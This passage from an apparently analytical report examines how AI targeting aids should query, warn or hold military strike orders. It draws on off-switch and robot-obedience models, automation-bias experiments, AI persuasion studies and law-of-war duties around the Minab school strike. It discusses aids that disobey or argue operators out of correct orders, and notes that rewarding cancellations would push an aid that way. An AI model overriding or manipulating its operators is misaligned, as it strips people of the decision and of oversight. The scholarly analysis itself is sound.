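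An aid can often search for the answer before asking anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for when to stop searching. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the missing fact is in the records, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. The chance for the next search falls to 17 per cent after one failure and 10 per cent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the records do not contain the fact.

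Wang and colleagues' main result concerns several agents that put questions to the same person. Which question that person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking that scores each question separately is always best. In a targeting cell, this means that c, the burden of asking a question, depends on the queue. A query about one building does little harm when few others are waiting, but in a queue of 40 it may delay the one about the clinic. The model lets an agent withdraw its question if it finds the answer first, which would suit an aid that is still searching other databases. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, whereas an operator who has confused two buildings may answer wrongly.

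### Abstaining when the probability is uncertain

The idea of passing doubtful cases to a person long predates language models. Chow's reject rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), sets out when a classification program should give no answer. In the two-class version, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and r for abstaining. The program should call a building military if the probability that it is military is above 1 − r, call it civilian if that probability is below r, and abstain in between. If r is 0.2, it abstains when the probability is between 20 and 80 per cent.

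That version treats both errors as equally bad. With L = 100, D = 20 and a penalty of 2 for passing the case to a person, the same reasoning would mean letting an order through if the doubt was below 2 per cent, dropping it above 90 per cent, and passing it on in between. The rule assumes that passing a case on settles it for a fixed penalty. In a targeting cell, the person who receives the case may be the one who made the mistake, which is why the threshold formula needs q and s.

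Doctors use similar thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) recommends withholding treatment when a disease is improbable, treating without further tests when it is very probable, and testing only when the probability is in between. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that this treats a test's accuracy as fixed. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cut-off for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this leads doctors to test too rarely. An operator's answer can also be graded, from "certain" to "fairly sure", so an aid with fixed values for q and s may ask too rarely.

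All these rules depend on the probability being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the program's probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. However, an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a program with a threshold of 80 per cent does not need to determine whether the true figure is 88 or 96. Similarly, an aid choosing between silence and a query about a building needs to determine only whether the doubt is above 2.4 per cent.

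Uncertainty about p does not change the rule for a single order. If the chance of a mistake is equally likely to be 1 or 20 per cent, the aid can use the average, 10.5 per cent, and send a query. A systematic error is more serious, and the harm depends on its direction. Suppose an aid puts the doubt about the building at 1 per cent when it is really 7.4 per cent. By staying silent, it gives up a net gain of 2.6. If it estimates 7.4 per cent when the doubt is really 1 per cent, the needless query causes a loss of only 0.7. An aid with an unreliable estimate should therefore lean towards asking about planned strikes. In the missile case it should lean towards silence, because a query at a doubt of 7.4 per cent would cause a loss of about 71.

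### Who sets the values

The values of L and D affect the threshold as much as the evidence does. If L for the planned strike rises from 100 to 1,000, perhaps because the building may hold ten times as many civilians, the threshold for a query falls to 0.24 per cent, which is below the average chance of a mistake in the 1,000-order example. An aid with no other evidence would then query every order. If L instead falls from 100 to 10, the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

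The numbers can also include an unstated moral judgement. In the missile case, D is 200 and L is 100. This could mean that the ship carries twice as many people as the aircraft it might hit by mistake, or that somebody has valued each sailor's life at twice a passenger's. The formula gives 62 per cent either way. Whoever sets the values should record the expected number of deaths separately from the weight given to each death, so that others can see which produced the threshold.

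Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, an early paper on when software should interrupt, describes a program called LookOut that let users set these values themselves. LookOut read a person's email and could do nothing, ask whether to schedule a meeting, or open the calendar without asking. Users could adjust how bad each outcome was or set the two thresholds directly. That works for a calendar because a bad setting mostly harms the user. A mistaken strike mostly harms other people, and an operator tired of queries could silence them by lowering L. A senior commander could set the values before the campaign instead, but would still be deciding for people who have no say.

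Some harms may not fit on one scale. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who can hold several scales of value at once. In one version of the model, an option ranks above another only if it is better on every scale. An aid using this rule could calculate the threshold under several sets of values. If a query were better under all of them, the aid would send one, and if the results differed, it could report the difference to whoever sets policy. Whether the law of war permits such weighing is a separate question, and a low p does not make an unlawful target lawful.

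### When deferring to a person is best

The threshold formula assumes that the operator keeps the final say after a query. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known formal model of obedience, that is, of when software should leave that decision to a person. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

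If the person knows the action's value and chooses rationally, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person allows good actions and stops bad ones, so their decision gives the robot the information it lacks. With the planned strike's values, waiting is worth 7.4 more than acting at once, the same gain as getting a perfect answer to a question.

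That advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person wrongly stops good strikes and wrongly allows bad ones equally often, waiting stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 29 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

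Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

π′ measures how sharply the person's approval rises with the action's true value, E[π′] is its average, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person is good at telling good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

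*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a robot might still not wait for a person's response. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it could not be certain that the response would reveal what the person really wants. An operator under pressure may approve a strike without reading the screen, and that approval gives the aid no information about whether the order is right.

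A more serious limitation for targeting aids is that the person in the original game knows everything relevant, while an operator giving a mistaken order does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which each side knows something the other does not. An assistant has to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the deletion code is for. The right code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system and scores −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system and scores −1.

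If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so always deferring is not best even when the person is perfectly rational. But if the assistant can tell the person which code it has, the person can choose correctly every time and the average reaches 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss.

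This result is the strongest theoretical argument for showing the operator the evidence instead of refusing the order. In the clinic case, an aid that displays the no-strike entry and the 90-metre gap has given the officer all its relevant information. An air-defence crew may not have time to take in all of an aid's information, and the result does not cover partial messages. In some of the games, the assistant's best policy was to defer less often when it could send a slightly longer message. Garber and colleagues also assume that getting the person's feedback carries no penalty and that the person and the assistant want the same outcome, so the result does not apply to an officer who knows the building is a clinic and wants to destroy it anyway.

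### Why a robot might disobey, and when it should not

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) starts from an order, which is closer to a targeting aid's situation. A person repeatedly tells a robot what to do, and the robot learns from those orders what the person wants. If the robot's model is correct, acting on its best estimate of the person's wishes never does worse on average than obeying every order. Always obeying is equally good only if the person always gives the best order.

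That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the model assumes that the person and the robot both see the true state of the world and that bad orders come from random errors in choosing. An officer with an out-of-date map can reason perfectly and still order a strike on a school, so perfect rationality would not make blind obedience safe for a targeting aid.

The case for disobedience also depends on the robot having a correct model of what the person wants. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the things the person cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors as well obeyed too much, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A targeting aid that tracked civilian harm but not the commander's plan could likewise wrongly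 dispute an order to hit a minor bridge, because it did not account for enemy reinforcements about to cross.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models improve. A query largely fits that advice because, unlike a refusal, it leaves the decision to the operator. Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and records how often it would have disobeyed the first order it received in each situation. If it would have disobeyed often, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. A targeting aid could do the same in exercises, recording the challenges it would have made without showing them. If it would have disputed many orders that later proved correct, its developers should find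 out what its model is missing before they let it interrupt anyone.

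## How operators respond to flags and queries

A warning prevents a mistaken strike only if the operator notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it in time. Warnings have failed at each of these steps. One operator's report may never have reached the Gettysburg's captain, and the headquarters at Bagram took 17 minutes to realize that a call about a hospital concerned its own gunship. The Vincennes's crew explained away the airliner's civilian code, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings before Minab.

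The chances of success at each step multiply, as with q in the threshold formula. Suppose, for illustration, that operators notice 95 per cent of an aid's warnings, understand 90 per cent of those, believe 40 per cent of the ones they understand, and act in time on 90 per cent of the ones they believe. The aid then stops about 31 per cent of the mistaken strikes it challenges. A louder alarm that every operator noticed would raise this to only 32 per cent. If operators instead believed 60 per cent of the warnings they understood, it would rise to 46 per cent.

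### Telling friend from enemy

A warning can help operators tell friends from enemies, or it can simply make them slower to shoot at anything. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of enemies the operator fires at, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of friends the operator fires at:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells the two groups apart. Bias, c, measures how ready the operator is to fire at either group. Positive values mean the operator is more ready to fire. The figures below are illustrative.

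| | Fires at enemies | Fires at friends | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| Warning that helps the operator tell them apart | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Warning that only makes the operator cautious | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | −0.4 |

Both warnings cut shots at friends by three-quarters, but the second also prevents 15 of every 100 correct shots at enemies. They would score the same on a test that counted only friendly-fire incidents.

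Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, used these measures in two experiments for Canada's defence research agency. In the first, 24 people played an infantry soldier in a simulation while friendly and enemy figures passed one at a time. They worked without help, with a rifle-mounted IFF light that turned blue when they aimed at a friend, or with a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Both aids reduced shots at friends, increased shots at enemies and improved sensitivity, and neither aid was significantly better than the other.

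In the second experiment, also with 24 people, the map sometimes ran ten seconds late. Participants still fired at more than 90 per cent of enemies, but they shot at friends much more often. Telling them about the delay made no difference. They always did the block with the notice after the one without it, so they may have kept a habit they had already formed. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the extra shots at friends, because these fell again when the map returned to real time.

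This counts against a simple notice that a data link is slow or down. A soldier who knows that a dot is ten seconds old still has to work out where the person it marks could be by now. A widening circle around a unit's last reported position would show this directly, though Bryant and Smith did not test one.

In the live-fire study *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification system while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. The system was 100 per cent reliable in some trials and 60 per cent in others. Its reliability affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, and using the system did not noticeably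 slow them down. A simple signal on the weapon may therefore take very little time, but a sentence on a screen takes longer to read.

Telling people about an aid's weaknesses can backfire. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Canadian defence researcher Justin Hollands described tests of an automatic target detector that was biased towards one kind of answer. Participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased.

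*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to match people's trust to an aid's real performance. The feedback did not help them use the advice more accurately, but making the aid more transparent had benefits. Together, these experiments suggest that a targeting aid should show the evidence about the particular target rather than rely on general cautions about its own accuracy.

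### Automation bias across nine countries

Automation bias can persist even when other information contradicts the software, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). The operator may never open the contrary evidence, although it is one click away, or, in a stronger form of the bias, may see it and follow the software anyway. Putting the evidence on the screen helps with the milder form but may do nothing about the stronger one.

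Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft.

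In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions said either that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were ongoing. The experimenters decided at random whether the suggestion was correct. This sequence resembles a query because the person commits to an answer before hearing the doubt.

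Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers, but that figure includes rounds in which the suggestion agreed with their first answer and gave them no reason to change. Such agreement would have been common, because there were two possible answers and the suggestions were right or wrong at random. When the suggestion contradicted their first answer, participants probably changed it much more than 23 per cent of the time.

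Horowitz and Kahn found that people moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to change their answer after an AI suggestion. Their chance of doing so was 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the least familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. A short introductory course could conceivably leave operators at the moderate level, where people were most easily swayed. However, the study measured familiarity and did not train anyone, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern.

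Among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew least about AI improved their answers in about half of the changes the algorithm prompted, while those who knew most did so in nearly 70 per cent.

Skill also made people harder for AI to influence. Participants who got no practice rounds right changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time after AI suggestions, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. The perfect scorers followed a well-tested algorithm about 20 per cent of the time and one still in testing 16 per cent. Participants followed a well-trained human analyst around 24 per cent of the time, however well they had done in practice. A skilled officer may therefore take a doubt more seriously if the aid shows that it came from a person. At Minab, a screen could have shown that an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019.

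### Comments on a decision already made

DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines a critiquing system as a program that takes in a problem and the user's partial or final solution and returns a critique. Such a system can work with limited knowledge, so it suits open-ended problems and users who do not want to hand over the decision. For example, a targeting aid can point out that a map lists a school at a building's location even if it cannot identify the building itself.

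Critiquing systems have had one of their clearest successes in blood banks, where technologists work out before a transfusion which antibodies in a patient's blood might attack the donor's. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave one group of medical technologists a critiquing system and another group no help. Across four cases, the group with the system misdiagnosed less often, by a margin that would occur by chance less than five times in a million if the system had no effect. The experiment didn't compare critiques with ordinary advice, so it shows only that critiques are better than no help.

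Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of presenting advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a statement of its confidence. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, which required them to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

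The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong. The remaining answers were other mistakes.

| Design | Followed the AI's error | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think first | 48% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think first reduced the harm, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all the meals, both kinds of aid raised the share of correct choices from 42 per cent to about 57. An aid can therefore improve results on average while making people more likely to miss its mistakes.

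The three thinking designs did not differ significantly. For a targeting aid, having the operator answer first is the most practical, because the operator has already given an order when the query appears. A 30-second wait would use up more than half of the 50 seconds in the air-defence example.

Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A developer who chose a version of a targeting aid by asking operators which they liked could easily pick one that lets more errors through. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, the thinking designs raised the share of participants who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

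### Alarm fatigue

Buçinca and colleagues' study took participants only about 15 minutes on average, but over months of daily use, false warnings accumulate and can lead to alarm fatigue. For example, hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and harmful drug interactions. Doctors commonly override most of these alerts, often for good reasons, such as when a patient has taken both drugs together for years.

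A high override rate therefore does not prove that an operator is careless. In the 1,000-order example, about 50 of the 54 challenged orders were correct, so an operator who judged every challenge perfectly would override 93 per cent of them, while one who had stopped reading the challenges would override them all. The two rates look similar in a monthly report, but the second operator lets through four more mistaken strikes.

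False challenges can make a careful operator careless. If each challenge has a 7.4 per cent chance of being right, there is a 46 per cent chance that the first ten are all false and a 21 per cent chance that the first 20 are. The operator may not find out when a challenge was right. If they cancel a strike because of one and nobody looks at the building again, they may remember the challenge as another interruption.

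Fatigue can also make queries do more harm than good. With the values used for the planned strike and a doubt of 7.4 per cent, a query is worthwhile if it stops half of mistaken strikes, but not if tired operators let it stop fewer than about 15 per cent. Operators pay less attention to later queries because of earlier false challenges, even though the aid is as accurate as before. An aid that recorded how often its queries changed an order could detect this decline and raise its threshold for querying.

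False warnings mainly make people slower to respond when an alarm sounds, while missed errors make them less willing to relax when it is silent. Removing a check that produces many false challenges could therefore make operators respond better to the remaining challenges, but they would need to know that the aid no longer runs that check.

### How far the results apply to combat

Work in hospitals and blood banks is more like planning a strike than like air defence. A technologist with a difficult sample has time to read a comment and run another test, much as a targeting officer can ask for a new image of a building. But the technologist can usually find out whether the diagnosis was right, while the officer may never learn what the building contained. An enemy may also have disguised the building, a kind of deception the laboratory doesn't face.

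The participants also differ from trained operators. Buçinca and colleagues paid people $2.50 to choose ingredients, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute in their study, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to behave differently. But their participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Trained operators would probably be less willing to change their answers, whether right or wrong.

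Bryant and Smith's simulation came closer to combat, and the military police fired real ammunition, but nobody shot back in either case. The experiments also left out rank. A captain who has announced a decision in front of the crew may find it harder to reverse than a volunteer alone at a keyboard would. The directions of these effects are therefore more likely to carry over than their sizes. False warnings probably reduce attention in a command post too, but nobody can predict by how much from a hospital's override rate.

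### Graded warnings

An aid can limit fatigue by showing how likely an order is to be mistaken, so that operators can save their attention for the serious cases. In the 1,000-order example, an independent second check would pick out about six of the 54 challenged orders. Of those six, 56 per cent would be mistaken, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the other 48. An aid with only one kind of warning would present all 54 the same way, while a graded aid could query the six and flag the rest.

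The operator would then answer about a ninth as many queries, and more than half of them would be justified. The 48 flagged orders would still include an average of 0.8 mistaken orders, and an operator in a hurry might miss the flag on a mistaken order. This risk is acceptable with the planned strike's values, because a doubt below 2.4 per cent does not justify a query.

Printing a percentage beside the warning may not be enough. Buçinca and colleagues tested a display that gave a simulated AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. A grade may have more effect if it also changes what the operator has to do, for example if a strong doubt brings up a question and a weak one only a line of text.

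How the aid states the risk of error could also affect an officer's response. An officer may read "7 per cent chance of error" as permission to go ahead, since it implies a 93 per cent chance of being right. "Fifteen times the usual risk of error" describes the same order but sounds alarming. Showing both figures would be fairer than choosing the one that produces the response the developers want. Either figure is misleading if the aid's probabilities are wrong, as the experimental Air Force program's were.

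### Three wordings for one doubt

In a hypothetical case, an officer orders a strike on a building that the target's file lists as a barracks. The newest image in the file is seven years old, and a current map shows a school at that address. The aid could point out the possible mistake in three ways.

| Wording | Text on the screen | What the officer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | "Caution: target information may be out of date." | Acknowledge it |
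| Reason | "The newest image is seven years old. A current map lists a school at this address." | Weigh the two facts, or explain them away |
| Question | "A current map lists a school at this address, and the newest image is seven years old. Which image from the past month, taken during school hours, shows military use?" | Name an image, ask for one, or answer that there is none |

The bare warning is the quickest to read but also the easiest to ignore. It would look the same for hundreds of other targets with old files, and it does not mention the school, the detail most likely to change the officer's mind.

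If the flag states that the map shows a school at the target, an officer who knows the area may recognise the school at once and cancel the strike. But an officer who is sure of the target can decide that the map must be wrong, and the flag's wording doesn't require the officer to check.

The aid should ask a question that the old file cannot answer, such as which recent image shows how the building is used. "Is this building a barracks?" would be a poor question, because the officer could look at the file and truthfully report that it lists the building as one. It also matters when the image was taken, because one from a night or a holiday would show an empty yard whether or not the building was a school. The aid should accept "there is none" as an answer, or officers under pressure will learn to name any recent image to clear the screen.

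A question like this suits a strike that is days away. If the aircraft is already close and no new image can arrive, the officer cannot answer usefully and could read the two facts alone more quickly. No published experiment appears to have compared these wordings in a targeting aid, so the case for the question rests on evidence from other tasks, where people catch more errors when a design makes them think.

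Small differences in wording can change how people judge a strike. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Scott Danielson and colleagues asked people whether they would approve a bombing that would also kill a bystander. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when the bystander was unidentified. According to Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024), people seem to assume that an unidentified person is an enemy. British participants were less willing than Americans to approve the bombing, which the researchers attributed to attitudes towards total war.

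The label "Occupants unknown" may be accurate, but it is risky because some officers could read it as a reason to go ahead. "A current map lists a school; nobody has checked who is inside" is just as accurate and reminds officers that children may be there. Officers from allied countries may also react differently to the same sentence, so a developer should not assume that wording tested in one country will work in another.

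### Silence read as approval

Operators who expect an aid to catch mistakes may take the absence of a flag as confirmation and check less carefully themselves. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about Minab, so seeing no flag could have reassured them.

The aid's silence carries some information, since it lowered the chance of a mistake from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent in the 1,000-order example. But this assumes operators still make only five mistakes in every 1,000 orders. Suppose the aid challenges 80 per cent of mistaken orders and half of those challenges succeed. It then stops 40 per cent of mistaken strikes, so three of the original five still go ahead. If operators check less and give nine mistaken orders instead of five, more than five go ahead, which is worse than having no aid.

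The absence of a friend signal is hard to interpret. In Bryant and Smith's first experiment, a rifle light turned blue for a friend and stayed dark for everyone else. A dark light reliably meant that the target was not a friend in that simulation, but on a battlefield it could also mean a friend with a dead battery or a broken transponder. The Gettysburg's crew faced the same ambiguity when their IFF set failed.

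An aid can reduce the problem by showing which checks it has run. Beside the order for the supposed barracks, it might show that the address is not on the no-strike list of 1 December, that no friendly unit has reported from within a kilometre, and that the aid has not compared any recent images. The last item matters most because it shows the officer which check remains to be done. A single green tick would hide the missing check and might look more authoritative than an empty screen.

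Operators may also stop reading such a list after seeing the same three lines on a few hundred orders, just as they stop reading false warnings. The aid could put the missing checks first and keep the list short by leaving out checks that never apply to the type of target.

### When an aid argues too well

An aid that uses a language model can argue with an operator, not just display a warning. That could help an operator who has misunderstood the evidence, but it could also persuade an operator to abandon a correct order. Most challenges in the 1,000-order example concern correct orders, so the aid would usually be arguing against an order that should stand.

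Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured AI's power to persuade in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them and could earn bonuses for success. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

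The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and it still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words at a human pace, the difference disappeared.

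A length limit is therefore a sensible precaution for a targeting aid, though it does not make the aid harmless. Even with a limit, the AI in the experiments was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by almost ten points. The experiments concerned policy questions, on which people can reasonably disagree, whereas an officer can often look at a picture of the building. But an officer with little time may have to rely on the aid's description of the picture.

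The values used for the planned strike show how persuasion can do harm. An ordinary query stops half of the mistaken strikes and loses 5 per cent of the correct ones. Its net gain over the 54 challenges is about 140, where preventing one mistaken strike counts as 100. A persuasive aid might stop 90 per cent of the mistaken strikes but also talk operators out of 30 per cent of the correct ones. Its net gain would be only about 50, because it would lose about 15 correct strikes instead of two or three.

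Rewarding an aid for every cancelled strike would push it towards that behaviour. A safer aid would state the evidence once, including whatever supports the order, and link to each source. In the school case, it would show the map entry and the report that first identified the building as a barracks. If the officer answers that a patrol walked through the building yesterday and found only soldiers, the aid should record the answer and let the order proceed, unless it has newer evidence.

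## Whether an aid should be able to hold or refuse an order

An officer can read the evidence, answer the aid's question and still be wrong. The aid must then either let the strike go ahead or block it. The law of war requires people to stop some attacks, but it gives software no authority of its own to stop them.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military (quoted in Wolf). They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty, but Boothby (2026) argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the treaty's rules on protecting civilians still bind all three. Human Rights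 Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the duty to cancel or suspend as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Article 52(3) of the same treaty requires attackers who are unsure whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is serving a military purpose to presume that it is not. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that since 2023 the manual has recognised a duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". The American position also protects a commander who attacks in good faith on the information available at the time. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) adds that the commander's belief must be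 reasonable as well as sincere.

A challenge can change which of these duties applies. In the example of the supposed barracks, the officer has no reason for doubt until the aid finds a map that lists a school at the address. Once the aid shows the officer that entry, the officer has to check it. Read strictly, the presumption would then rule out the strike until something settled the question, as a hold would. A recent image of children in the yard would make it apparent that the building was a school, and the officer would have to cancel the strike.

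The rules do not specify how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption. If any map entry were enough, an enemy could protect a missile store by editing a public map, but if near-certainty were required, the presumption would protect hardly anyone.

Which precautions are feasible depends on the time, information and technical means available, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). A targeting aid therefore affects what the standard requires. A commander may reasonably say there was no time if analysts have to compare every target with public maps by hand, but that excuse is much weaker when software can do it in a second. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) goes further, arguing that if planners have a system that can flag old data, failing to set it up properly is itself a breach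 of the duty to take precautions.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear that if everyone strikes thousands of targets in a few days, that pace may come to seem normal, and courts and commanders may accept less checking as reasonable. They value "friction", their term for the pauses in which people can doubt and verify. A hold would restore some of that friction, but only for the orders that the aid singles out.

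The duty to suspend continues after the first weapon lands. Three missiles hit the Minab school compound, and Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between them. Boothby asks whether the weapon carried a camera that could have shown its operator a school in time to divert the weapon. An aid could hold the remaining weapons in a salvo if the first impact, or camera footage from the approach, showed something that did not match the file.

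None of these duties falls on the software. A program cannot stand trial, and Just Security concludes that a person must remain accountable at the point of approval. Völkerrechtsblog argues that commanders must also assess how reliable their AI systems are, so "the aid raised no objection" would not be a complete defence. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told subordinates to distinguish fighters from civilians at every level, down to "the individual tactical decision", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Two months earlier, Defense Secretary Hegseth had promised "No stupid rules of engagement" in the Iran operation. An officer who has heard both may well be unsure whether superiors will consider it diligent or timid to pause over a doubt.

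### What an override does to a commander's responsibility

Suppose the aid shows the school on the map, the commander overrides the challenge, and the missile kills children. The log proves that the commander saw the warning, but how much that matters depends on which rule a court applies.

A breach of the duty to verify becomes easier to prove, because the commander had a specific reason to check and did not. But a failure to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. Kumar writes that a court would also need to find a serious violation and criminal intent, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully". The US military generally takes that word to mean "deliberately". After the Kunduz hospital strike, it found that some personnel had broken the law of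 armed conflict but said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

Just Security also takes the narrower view of the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. On that reading, even gross negligence would not be enough. Commanders can also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but only if they knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. In March 2026, Just Security thought command responsibility unlikely at Minab unless someone had specifically warned the commanders about the misclassification. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because prosecutors need only show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it.

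The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed were probably not specific enough. An alert that a file is seven years old is good evidence of dereliction if the commander was supposed to have old files reviewed, but it is weaker evidence that the commander knew of a particular danger to a school. A commander who bypassed the alert "A current map lists a school at this address" would find it much harder to deny knowing of that danger.

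The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission said this went beyond negligence because the United States had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in Ynetnews, 2026, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*). It therefore had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in the strike.

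"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the mission had no reply from the United States and no access to the results of its investigation. Specialists who accept much of the report still criticise this part. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the reasoning, though its author has no doubt that American forces committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. An aid's log would record what the people who approved the strike knew. A log showing a specific warning about the school would strongly support the mission's finding, while one showing only routine age alerts would not settle the question.

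A log can also help the commander. Boothby stresses that investigators must judge a decision on the information available at the time. Because most challenges are false, an override is not in itself a sign of fault. If the commander wrote "patrol walked through at 09:00 yesterday, soldiers only", and the patrol's report exists, the record shows that the decision was reasonable, even if it later proved wrong.

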